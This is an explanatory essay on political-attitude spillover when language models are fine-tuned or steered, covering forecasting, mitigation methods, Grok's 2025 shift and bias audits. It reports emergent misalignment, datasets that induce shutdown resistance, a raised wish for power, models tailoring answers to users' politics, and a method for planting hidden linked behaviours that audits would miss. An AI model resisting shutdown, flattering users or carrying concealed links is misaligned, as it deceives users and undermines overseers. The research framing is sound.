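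The probes would probably also be the main source of error when predicting side effects on political attitudes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's prediction with the real change in activations after steering, the correlations improved little, so most of the error came from the probes. A political probe must also separate a position from the vocabulary that usually comes with it.

A political test would also have to hold the persona constant. Kozlowski and colleagues provide a suitable design. They steer along each of their 33 word-meaning directions under a liberal and a conservative persona, and measure the shift on the other 32, which gives 1,056 ordered pairs. They compare these shifts with the similarities between directions under the same persona, the opposite persona and the default assistant. If similarities from the default assistant predict the shifts poorly, a developer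 would need a new forecast for each persona.

### Previewing fine-tuning with a few examples

Graham and colleagues propose a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning that takes little compute and works even on a closed model. They put five randomly chosen training examples in the original model's prompt, tell it to keep the same perspective on all topics, and ask it the test questions. They repeat this with five different draws and average the results. They use *amplification* to mean how much further fine-tuning moves the model than the examples do.

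The table gives the shifts for GPT-4.1, and negative numbers mean a move to the right. These shifts differ slightly from the earlier figures because they come from a different run of the evaluation.

| Category | Right, preview | Right, fine-tuned | Left, preview | Left, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen economics questions | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Criminal justice | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
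| Non-Western politics | +0.03 | −0.26 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Environment and nature | −0.08 | −0.32 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Health and medicine | 0.00 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| Average of all ten untargeted categories | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.21 |

The left-leaning preview showed about 70% of the eventual shift, while the right-leaning one showed about 5% and, on criminal justice, a shift in the wrong direction. Yet the right-leaning preview produced most of the shift in the economics answers, so the model had clearly picked up the slant of the examples but didn't apply it to other topics.

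For the right-leaning data, a developer who ran no preview and guessed that every topic would move with the slant of the data would have been correct in all ten categories for both models. Graham and colleagues' conclusion that the preview indicates the direction of the effect is therefore too strong for this data.

Part of the problem may be that such prompts push GPT-4.1 to the left whatever their slant. Examples from the classical-music snob also moved it left, while fine-tuning on the same material moved it slightly right on average. Comparing two opposed previews would cancel any shared push. The left-leaning preview was to the left of the right-leaning one in all ten categories, and the fine-tuned models were ordered the same way.

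Even this comparison didn't show which topics would move most. The gap between the previews was smallest, at 0.11, on criminal justice, non-Western politics and history before 1900. After fine-tuning, these three were among the four categories with the largest gaps.

The preview is least reliable for the most extreme answers, because the original model's safety training still suppresses them. When Graham and colleagues tested it with examples of the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, the model didn't become misaligned. They describe this as the correct result, since prompting can't override safety training. But it is a serious forecasting error, because a developer relying on the preview would have concluded that the dataset was harmless.

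A second outside test, using the dataset from Chua and colleagues' *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), went better. Fine-tuning a model on this dataset, in which it says it is conscious, also changes other attitudes, such as whether it wants more power. Across 20 of these attitudes, the average rate was 31.5% after fine-tuning and 27.4% with ten examples in the prompt. Telling the model to pretend to be conscious gave 82.3%. The ten-example preview was still off by 14 percentage points on a typical attitude, but its errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the average. For the wish for more power, it gave 87%, compared with 51% after fine-tuning.

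### Screening the training data

Another approach examines the training answers from inside the model. For future work on political spillover, Graham and colleagues point to Runjin Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, computed from the difference between activations when a model shows the trait and when it doesn't. To screen a dataset, researchers compare its answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

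projection difference = average of (h_data − h_own) · v

Here h_data is the activation on the dataset's answer, h_own is the activation on the model's own answer, and v is the persona vector. Subtracting h_own removes much of what comes from the prompt alone.

Chen and colleagues tested this on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Models trained on datasets with a larger projection difference showed more of the trait. They also scored individual examples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the highest-scoring examples increased the trait more than training on random ones, even after another model had removed the examples that openly displayed it. The method is therefore promising for data like the economics answers, which look harmless one at a time.

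For politics, v could be an issue direction. Suppose the economics answers differ from the model's own by (0.5, 0) on average. With the earlier tax direction (1, 0) and abortion direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection difference is 0.5 on tax and 0.3 on abortion, so the screen would predict spillover to abortion. But the 0.3 comes entirely from the overlap between the two directions, and overlap predicts the side effects of steering poorly. It is not yet known whether it predicts those of fine-tuning any better. Screening also requires access to activations, which outside researchers don't have for GPT-4.1.

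A simpler option is to have someone read the training data and guess its side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 6,575 small datasets for testing such guesses. They used an automated search to find datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours in models trained on them, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown.

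Machine-learning researchers looked at some of these datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because most datasets cause several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets cause. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model scored 57%, against 12.5% for random guessing.

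These figures probably understate how well people would do on ordinary data, because the search favoured datasets with effects that are hard to predict. Most people who read the right-leaning economics answers would guess that they move the model right. Fewer would guess that balanced answers also move it right, or that a music snob's opinions move it left on the environment.

Developers can also train a smaller model on the data first. In Ye and colleagues' tests, 72% of the datasets caused the same behaviour in all five other models they tried. The figure was only 53% for datasets whose effects all three forecasting models had predicted wrongly. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) similarly gives a forecaster the results from weaker models trained on the same data.

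In the economics experiments, a trial on Gemma 3 12B would have shown the direction of GPT-4.1's shifts, but without the balanced data as a control, it would have misled researchers about their cause. One trial may also not be enough, since some of Ye and colleagues' datasets lost their effect when the researchers trained the same model on them again.

### Whether human opinions could serve as a forecast

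A forecast based on opinion surveys would take the least work. A model that accurately imitated Americans would move 0.70 standard deviations on social issues for each standard deviation it moved on economics.

Graham and colleagues' results look roughly consistent with this. In the figures used to test the preview, fine-tuning moved the other topics, on average, about 80% to 90% as far as it moved economics. But the judge's scores aren't in human standard deviations, so the rough match could be a coincidence. A stricter test, which nobody seems to have run, would check whether the topics Americans link most closely to economics also moved furthest.

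The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Chuang and colleagues. They gave a model one of a person's opinions, and its match to that person improved mainly on topics that a human survey had grouped with that opinion. They scored the improvement from 0%, meaning no better than with demographic details alone, to 100%, meaning as good as a model given the answers. On supernatural beliefs, including one opinion in the prompt produced a gain of 32% to 61%, depending on the model. On polarised political topics such as gun control and climate change, the gain was only 3% to 15%, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the opinion produced a gain of 14%.

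Some of that last gain did not depend on the human pattern. Fine-tuning on an opinion from the same group cut the average error on the political topics from 1.41 to 1.25. Fine-tuning on an opinion from a different group, which was irrelevant according to the survey, still cut it to 1.35, more than a third of that improvement.

The political result may look weak because the survey's demographic data already included political leaning, so one more partisan opinion may have added little information. The experiment also measured how well a model's answers matched those of particular people, not how far the answers moved, and they could move a long way on every topic without matching anyone's.

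Like cosine similarity, a correlation between two opinions is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself predict side effects that differ by direction. When Kai Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 on right-leaning answers about immigration, its score on race moved by 0.64, but training it on right-leaning answers about race moved its score on immigration by 0.11. Multiplying the correlation found in people by a measure of how easily the model moves on each issue could account for this difference, but not for cases where the two effects have opposite signs.

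The forecast also depends on whose opinions it is based on. A developer using an Austrian survey would expect a model pushed right on economics to move left on social issues, while one using an American survey would expect it to move right. An Austrian developer might still get a more accurate forecast from the American survey if the model learned its politics mainly from American text.

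## Changing one attitude while leaving the others alone

A developer who wants to change a model's attitude on tax and nothing else has to measure three things:

- *intended movement*, the shift on tax
- *spillover*, the shift on every other issue
- *loss of ability*, the drop in performance on general tasks such as mathematics

A measure of spillover shouldn't let opposite shifts cancel. If a model moves 0.3 right on abortion and 0.3 left on immigration, its average shift is zero, although both attitudes changed. The root mean square avoids this by squaring the shifts, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives 0.3 here. Spillover should also be compared with the intended shift, because a weaker intervention reduces both. If tax is the target, a method that shifts the model by 0.2 on tax and 0.15 on the other issues has half the spillover of one that shifts it by 0.4 and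 0.3, but it is no more selective.

A test of general ability can miss spillover. Graham and colleagues made a right-leaning and a left-leaning version of GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it on economics answers. Both versions shifted on all ten untargeted topics, but their scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, barely changed. The original model solved 94.6% of the problems, the right-leaning version 94.1% and the left-leaning version 94.5%.

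### Removing the overlap between directions

The simplest steering method is to push only along the part of the tax direction that is perpendicular to the abortion direction. In the two-number example, that part is (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. Each unit of push along it raises the tax reading by 0.8 and leaves the abortion reading unchanged, so raising the tax reading by 2 requires a push of 2.5. From the earlier starting point of (0.5, 1), this push moves the activation to (2.5, −0.5), where the tax reading has risen from 0.5 to 2.5 and the abortion reading is still 1.1.

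The more the directions overlap, the harder the developer has to push to get the same movement. If the cosine similarity between two directions is c, the perpendicular part keeps √(1 − c²) of the intended movement. At a similarity of 0.9 that is 0.44, so the developer has to push 2.3 times as hard. Protecting more issues also reduces the movement. With five other issues, all at a similarity of 0.6 to tax and to one another, 0.69 of it remains. If the tax direction were a combination of the protected directions, there would be no perpendicular part left.

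This guarantee covers the readings at one layer, not the model's answers. Bhandari and colleagues could not separate personality traits this way, which suggests that later layers may extract abortion attitudes from a different direction.

When Ong and colleagues steered non-political behaviours, the side effects followed a few shared patterns, equivalent to fewer than five independent dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled data. If political side effects are similar, another approach would be to protect a few broad patterns, such as the model's tendency to elaborate, which might prevent more side effects than protecting a long list of issues. The number of side effects also depends on which behaviour is steered. In the smallest of their three models, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

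### Choosing the least disruptive push

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit the change along all other directions at once. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction. Among the activations x that meet both conditions, it looks for the one that minimises

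(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation, and Σ is a matrix that measures how strongly ordinary text activates each direction. The penalty for a change is larger along directions that ordinary text activates more strongly.

As a rough analogy, the activation is a point on a globe, the target direction is the north pole, and the required similarity to the target is a line of latitude. Simple rotation moves the activation straight north to that line. COAST can also move it east or west along the line, to the point where the change does the least damage.

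The researchers tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests and measuring how much this lowered their scores on six general benchmarks. When both methods steered equally well, COAST was up to 20% more accurate on the benchmarks than simply adding a vector. But it barely improved on simple rotation. Its average success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points below rotation's to 2.1 points above, and its average accuracy was within 0.3 points of rotation's. Most of the gain over adding a vector therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, not from the weighting.

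In one model, the correlation between the damage score and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. The comparison included many steering strengths, which weakens this evidence. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so the two would correlate even if the score didn't predict which of two equally strong interventions lowers accuracy less.

None of the benchmarks was political. Ordinary text probably makes very little use of the directions for attitudes to abortion, so the standard weighting would give them little protection. Nguyen and colleagues allow other weightings, so a developer could give extra weight to the directions for abortion and immigration. That would be a softer version of removing the overlap, and it would still protect the directions rather than the model's answers.

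### Freezing the neurons that topics share

Zhang and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method called InhibitFT. They first find the general neurons, the ones that change most on all six topics in their dataset. They then fine-tune the original model as usual on right-leaning answers about one topic, but keep these neurons' output weights and biases fixed.

They measured spillover as the root mean square shift on the other five topics, on a stance scale from −1 to 1. As a control, they also froze randomly chosen neurons. These are the averages over the six training topics:

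| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Spillover remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduces spillover by about 20% on average. In three of the four models, this figure matches the absolute drop on the stance scale, such as from 0.63 to 0.42. The relative reduction is larger, at 33% to 40%, but about two-thirds of the spillover remains.

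The benefit also varies by topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the general neurons halved the spillover from training on crime, from 0.85 to 0.43, but barely reduced the spillover from training on science, from 0.55 to 0.51.

Freezing random neurons didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues report that attitudes on the trained topic still shifted as much as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. If so, the method makes the change more selective rather than just weaker.

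Zhang and colleagues chose the 5% threshold for general neurons after trying eight values from 2.5% to 25%. In Llama 3.1 8B, average spillover was 0.51 at 2.5%, about 0.42 at both 5% and 7.5%, and 0.58 at 25%. They say spillover rises at high thresholds because the method no longer separates general from topic-specific neurons precisely.

That explanation is incomplete. A neuron in the top 5% for every topic is also in the top 25% for every topic, so the 25% setting freezes all the same neurons and many more, yet spillover returned almost to its ordinary level. Training may then change the unfrozen parts, such as the attention layers, and those changes may be just as broad. Frozen neurons can also behave differently after training, because changes in earlier layers alter their inputs.

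Zhang and colleagues used the same six topics to locate the general neurons and to measure spillover, so the benefit may be smaller on other topics, such as foreign policy. They also checked general ability only by scoring how grammatical and relevant the answers were. The grammar scores were around 0.04 with or without freezing, which is implausibly low for fluent text if the scale runs from 0 to 1. A maths or reasoning test would be more informative.

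The method also requires a lot of extra training. To find the general neurons, a developer has to fine-tune 12 copies of the model, one for each side of each topic, before starting the training they want.

### Mixing in generic data

Mixing generic examples into the training data is much cheaper and doesn't require access to the model's activations. Graham and colleagues retrained their two economics models on a mixture of 200 economics answers and 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and how-to questions. The table shows the shifts on the ten untargeted topics, with negative numbers to the right:

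| Training data | Average shift without mixing | Average shift with mixing | Topics that still shifted significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −0.02 | 2 of 10 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.19 | +0.10 | 10 of 10 |

Mixing removed nearly all of the right-trained model's average shift, although its shift on the environment was still −0.10. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original leftward lean, because right-leaning data have to counteract that lean and so lose more of their effect when diluted.

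The generic data may also have moved both models left. The gap between them fell by about 70%, from 0.39 to 0.12, while their midpoint moved left from roughly zero to +0.04. The generic answers sounded like a helpful assistant, and writing the economics answers in a chatbot's tone had also weakened the right-leaning version more than the left-leaning one. Training a model on the generic answers alone would show whether they cause a leftward shift.

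Graham and colleagues see the same imbalance in answers to extreme right-wing prompts, but these prompts are a poor test of the left-trained model. On a scale where 1 means nothing extreme, the original model scored 0.86. The right-trained model scored 0.60 without mixing and 0.78 with it. The left-trained model scored 0.88 without mixing, slightly above the original, so there was no loss for mixing to reverse. A fair comparison would also use extreme left-wing prompts.

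The biggest gap is that Graham and colleagues don't report how far the mixed models moved on economics, where the change was intended. If mixing in generic data weakened that shift as much as the others, it made the training less effective without making it more selective. It is also unclear how much generic data to use, because Kai Chen and colleagues' partisan answers still had a substantial effect when they were diluted much more heavily.

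### Retraining the base model to resist broad change

Another approach prepares the model before fine-tuning. In 2026, a researcher tried this on emergent misalignment, using Qwen2.5-7B and repeating the following steps five times.

1. Fine-tune the model on bad medical advice, storing everything it learns in an adapter, a small set of added weights.
2. Freeze the adapter and train the base model underneath it. With the adapter attached, the model has to answer ordinary, non-medical prompts as the original model would.
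3. Alternate this with training in which the adapter is detached, so that the base model keeps its normal behaviour.
4. Discard the adapter and train a new one on the changed base model.

The base model thus learns to cancel the broad effects of an adapter while leaving its medical effects mostly alone. The researcher then fine-tuned the original and retrained models on three kinds of harmful advice:

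| Advice used in fine-tuning | Misaligned answers on the same subject | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Financial | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
| Sports | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

Spillover fell by about half or more in every case. The models still learned the advice on finance and sports, which weren't used in the retraining, as thoroughly as before. The experiment is good evidence that training can weaken a link between behaviours, and not only for the dataset that revealed it. But it was a small proof of concept on one model, it didn't measure general ability, and it concerned misalignment rather than politics.

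A political version would fine-tune adapters on left-leaning and right-leaning tax answers, then train the base model to keep its original answers on abortion, immigration and other topics. Misalignment is an easier case, because almost nobody wants training on bad medical advice to make a model malicious elsewhere. With politics, the developer would have to decide which answers should stay the same.

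The procedure can also create links. In a related test, the researcher trained a model to express a love of owls whenever an adapter had made it misaligned. The base model behaved normally, but after fine-tuning on harmful financial advice, it named the owl as its favourite animal in 91.7% of answers. A developer could presumably hide a political link in the same way, and a survey of the released model would not find it.

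### Whether the other attitudes should stay put

Some attitudes should change together because they rest on the same reasons. Suppose a developer trains a model to support assisted dying on the grounds that adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. That principle is also relevant to whether the state should ban recreational drugs. If the model still defends the ban because the state must protect adults from themselves, a user who asks both questions will get answers based on incompatible principles. The model could explain why the two cases differ, or its answer on drugs could change. A method guaranteed to keep every other attitude fixed would prevent the second option.

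Much of the spillover in fine-tuning experiments has no such justification. Graham and colleagues report these answers from models trained on narrow and apparently harmless material:

- The model trained on right-leaning economics suggested that "social contagion" might explain the rise in young people identifying as transgender.
- The model trained on right-leaning business advice called a workforce with 20% women in science and technology "the natural equilibrium".
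- The model trained on a pop and hip-hop fan's opinions called a landlord who lives off inherited property "mostly a parasite".

Nobody selected the training data to produce these views, and they don't follow from arguments about taxes, pricing or songs. They resemble the views of a familiar kind of speaker. This combination of views may also be specific to certain countries, since economic and social opinions are almost uncorrelated in the median country. A company could end up with a business assistant that takes one side of American cultural disputes when talking to customers in other countries.

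The reasons in the training answers can be used to separate consistency from spillover. Before training, reviewers could judge, for each test question, whether someone who accepted those reasons would have grounds to change their answer, and in which direction. Movement in that direction would count as consistency, and all other movement as spillover. Reviewers should come from both left and right, because they will disagree about some questions. For example, the argument that markets allocate resources better than regulators do also applies to emissions rules, so part of the economics models' shift on the environment may be consistent.

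This standard shouldn't require perfect consistency, since persuading people on one issue rarely changes their other opinions, even when those opinions are correlated. But a model that argues from a principle in one answer and rejects it in the next is less useful to someone trying to think a question through. Preventing a change in one attitude from shifting others along party lines therefore seems worth doing only if attitudes connected by reasoning still change together.

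Most of the methods can't distinguish overlap that comes from shared reasons from overlap that comes from party loyalty. Tax and abortion could have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in either case, and removing the overlap removes both kinds. Freezing general neurons and mixing in generic data don't separate them either. Retraining the base model is more promising because the developer chooses the prompts on which answers have to stay the same, and can leave out those that share reasons with the training topic.

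### Grok's uneven move to the right

In 2025, xAI openly tried to change the politics of Grok, a chatbot the public was already using. It did this mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said he would fix the answer by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates instead. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that users were noticing a wider shift, including an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

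The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper measured the change issue by issue, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters put the questions to Grok through its developer interface, repeating them with system prompts from different dates. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy.

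Accounts of the other answers differ. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social topics, but that doesn't show which way its answers had moved. If FlowingData is right, the new instructions moved Grok's economic and social attitudes in opposite directions, which a single left–right shift can't explain.

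The Times examined thousands of answers, but the leftward result rests on only about 14 questions, a third of the 41. The result wasn't uniform either. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to two on 11 July.

These shifts don't strictly measure spillover, because xAI's instructions didn't target a single issue. xAI told Grok, for example, to be "politically incorrect" and not to trust mainstream media blindly. But the instructions did have effects that xAI didn't want. In early July, after xAI told it to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew that instruction. The business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which suggests that most of the slant came from the instructions and not from the model's weights.

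A later Washington Post test also found a limited change. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots in the test, but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, also frequently gave left-leaning answers. The Post asked more than two dozen questions and limited each answer to 30 words, according to a copy of the story in Jewish World Review. The test may exaggerate one-sidedness because 30 words leave little room for both sides, but every chatbot had the same limit.

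### What even-handedness tests would miss

Developers test their models for political bias, but they mostly don't test whether one attitude can be changed without changing the others. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that it aims for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes two tests for political bias. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives its model paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both companies examine one answer at a time.

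An average over many issues can hide the pattern that FlowingData describes, because opposite shifts cancel. Paired prompts can also miss a shift, because writing on request doesn't show which position a model takes by default. A model may write equally good essays for and against a tax rise even though its ordinary answers about tax have moved.

Grok might not pick from the options in a forced-choice questionnaire, because one of xAI's 2025 system prompts allowed it to ignore a required format on subjective political questions.

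Single questions also can't show how a chatbot adapts to its user. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed this identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT moved toward every user's view, while Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else. A test that discarded refusals would miss the patterns for Gemma and Claude.

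On abortion, Grok adapted its answers to conservative users but gave liberal users centrist answers. It also adapted its answers on gun control, although the users had said nothing about guns. A user's attitude on one topic changed Grok's answers on another without any retraining, because Grok inferred the user's general ideology. A developer could therefore remove every link between abortion and guns in a model's default answers and still find the two linked in conversation.

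The study also found that Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Timoneda reports that the average position stayed flat, so a bias score alone would have missed the change. Changes in the answers to different groups can cancel out. For example, using invented scores, answers of −2 to liberals, 0 to centrists and +2 to conservatives average zero, and so do answers of −1, −1 and +2.

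Outsiders may need to do some of this testing, because a developer can change a system prompt at any time. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a method for monitoring whether a provider is steering its model's political views, and uses Grok as one example. To detect spillover, a monitor would have to ask the same questions before and after each update, report each issue separately, vary the user's stated politics and count refusals as results.
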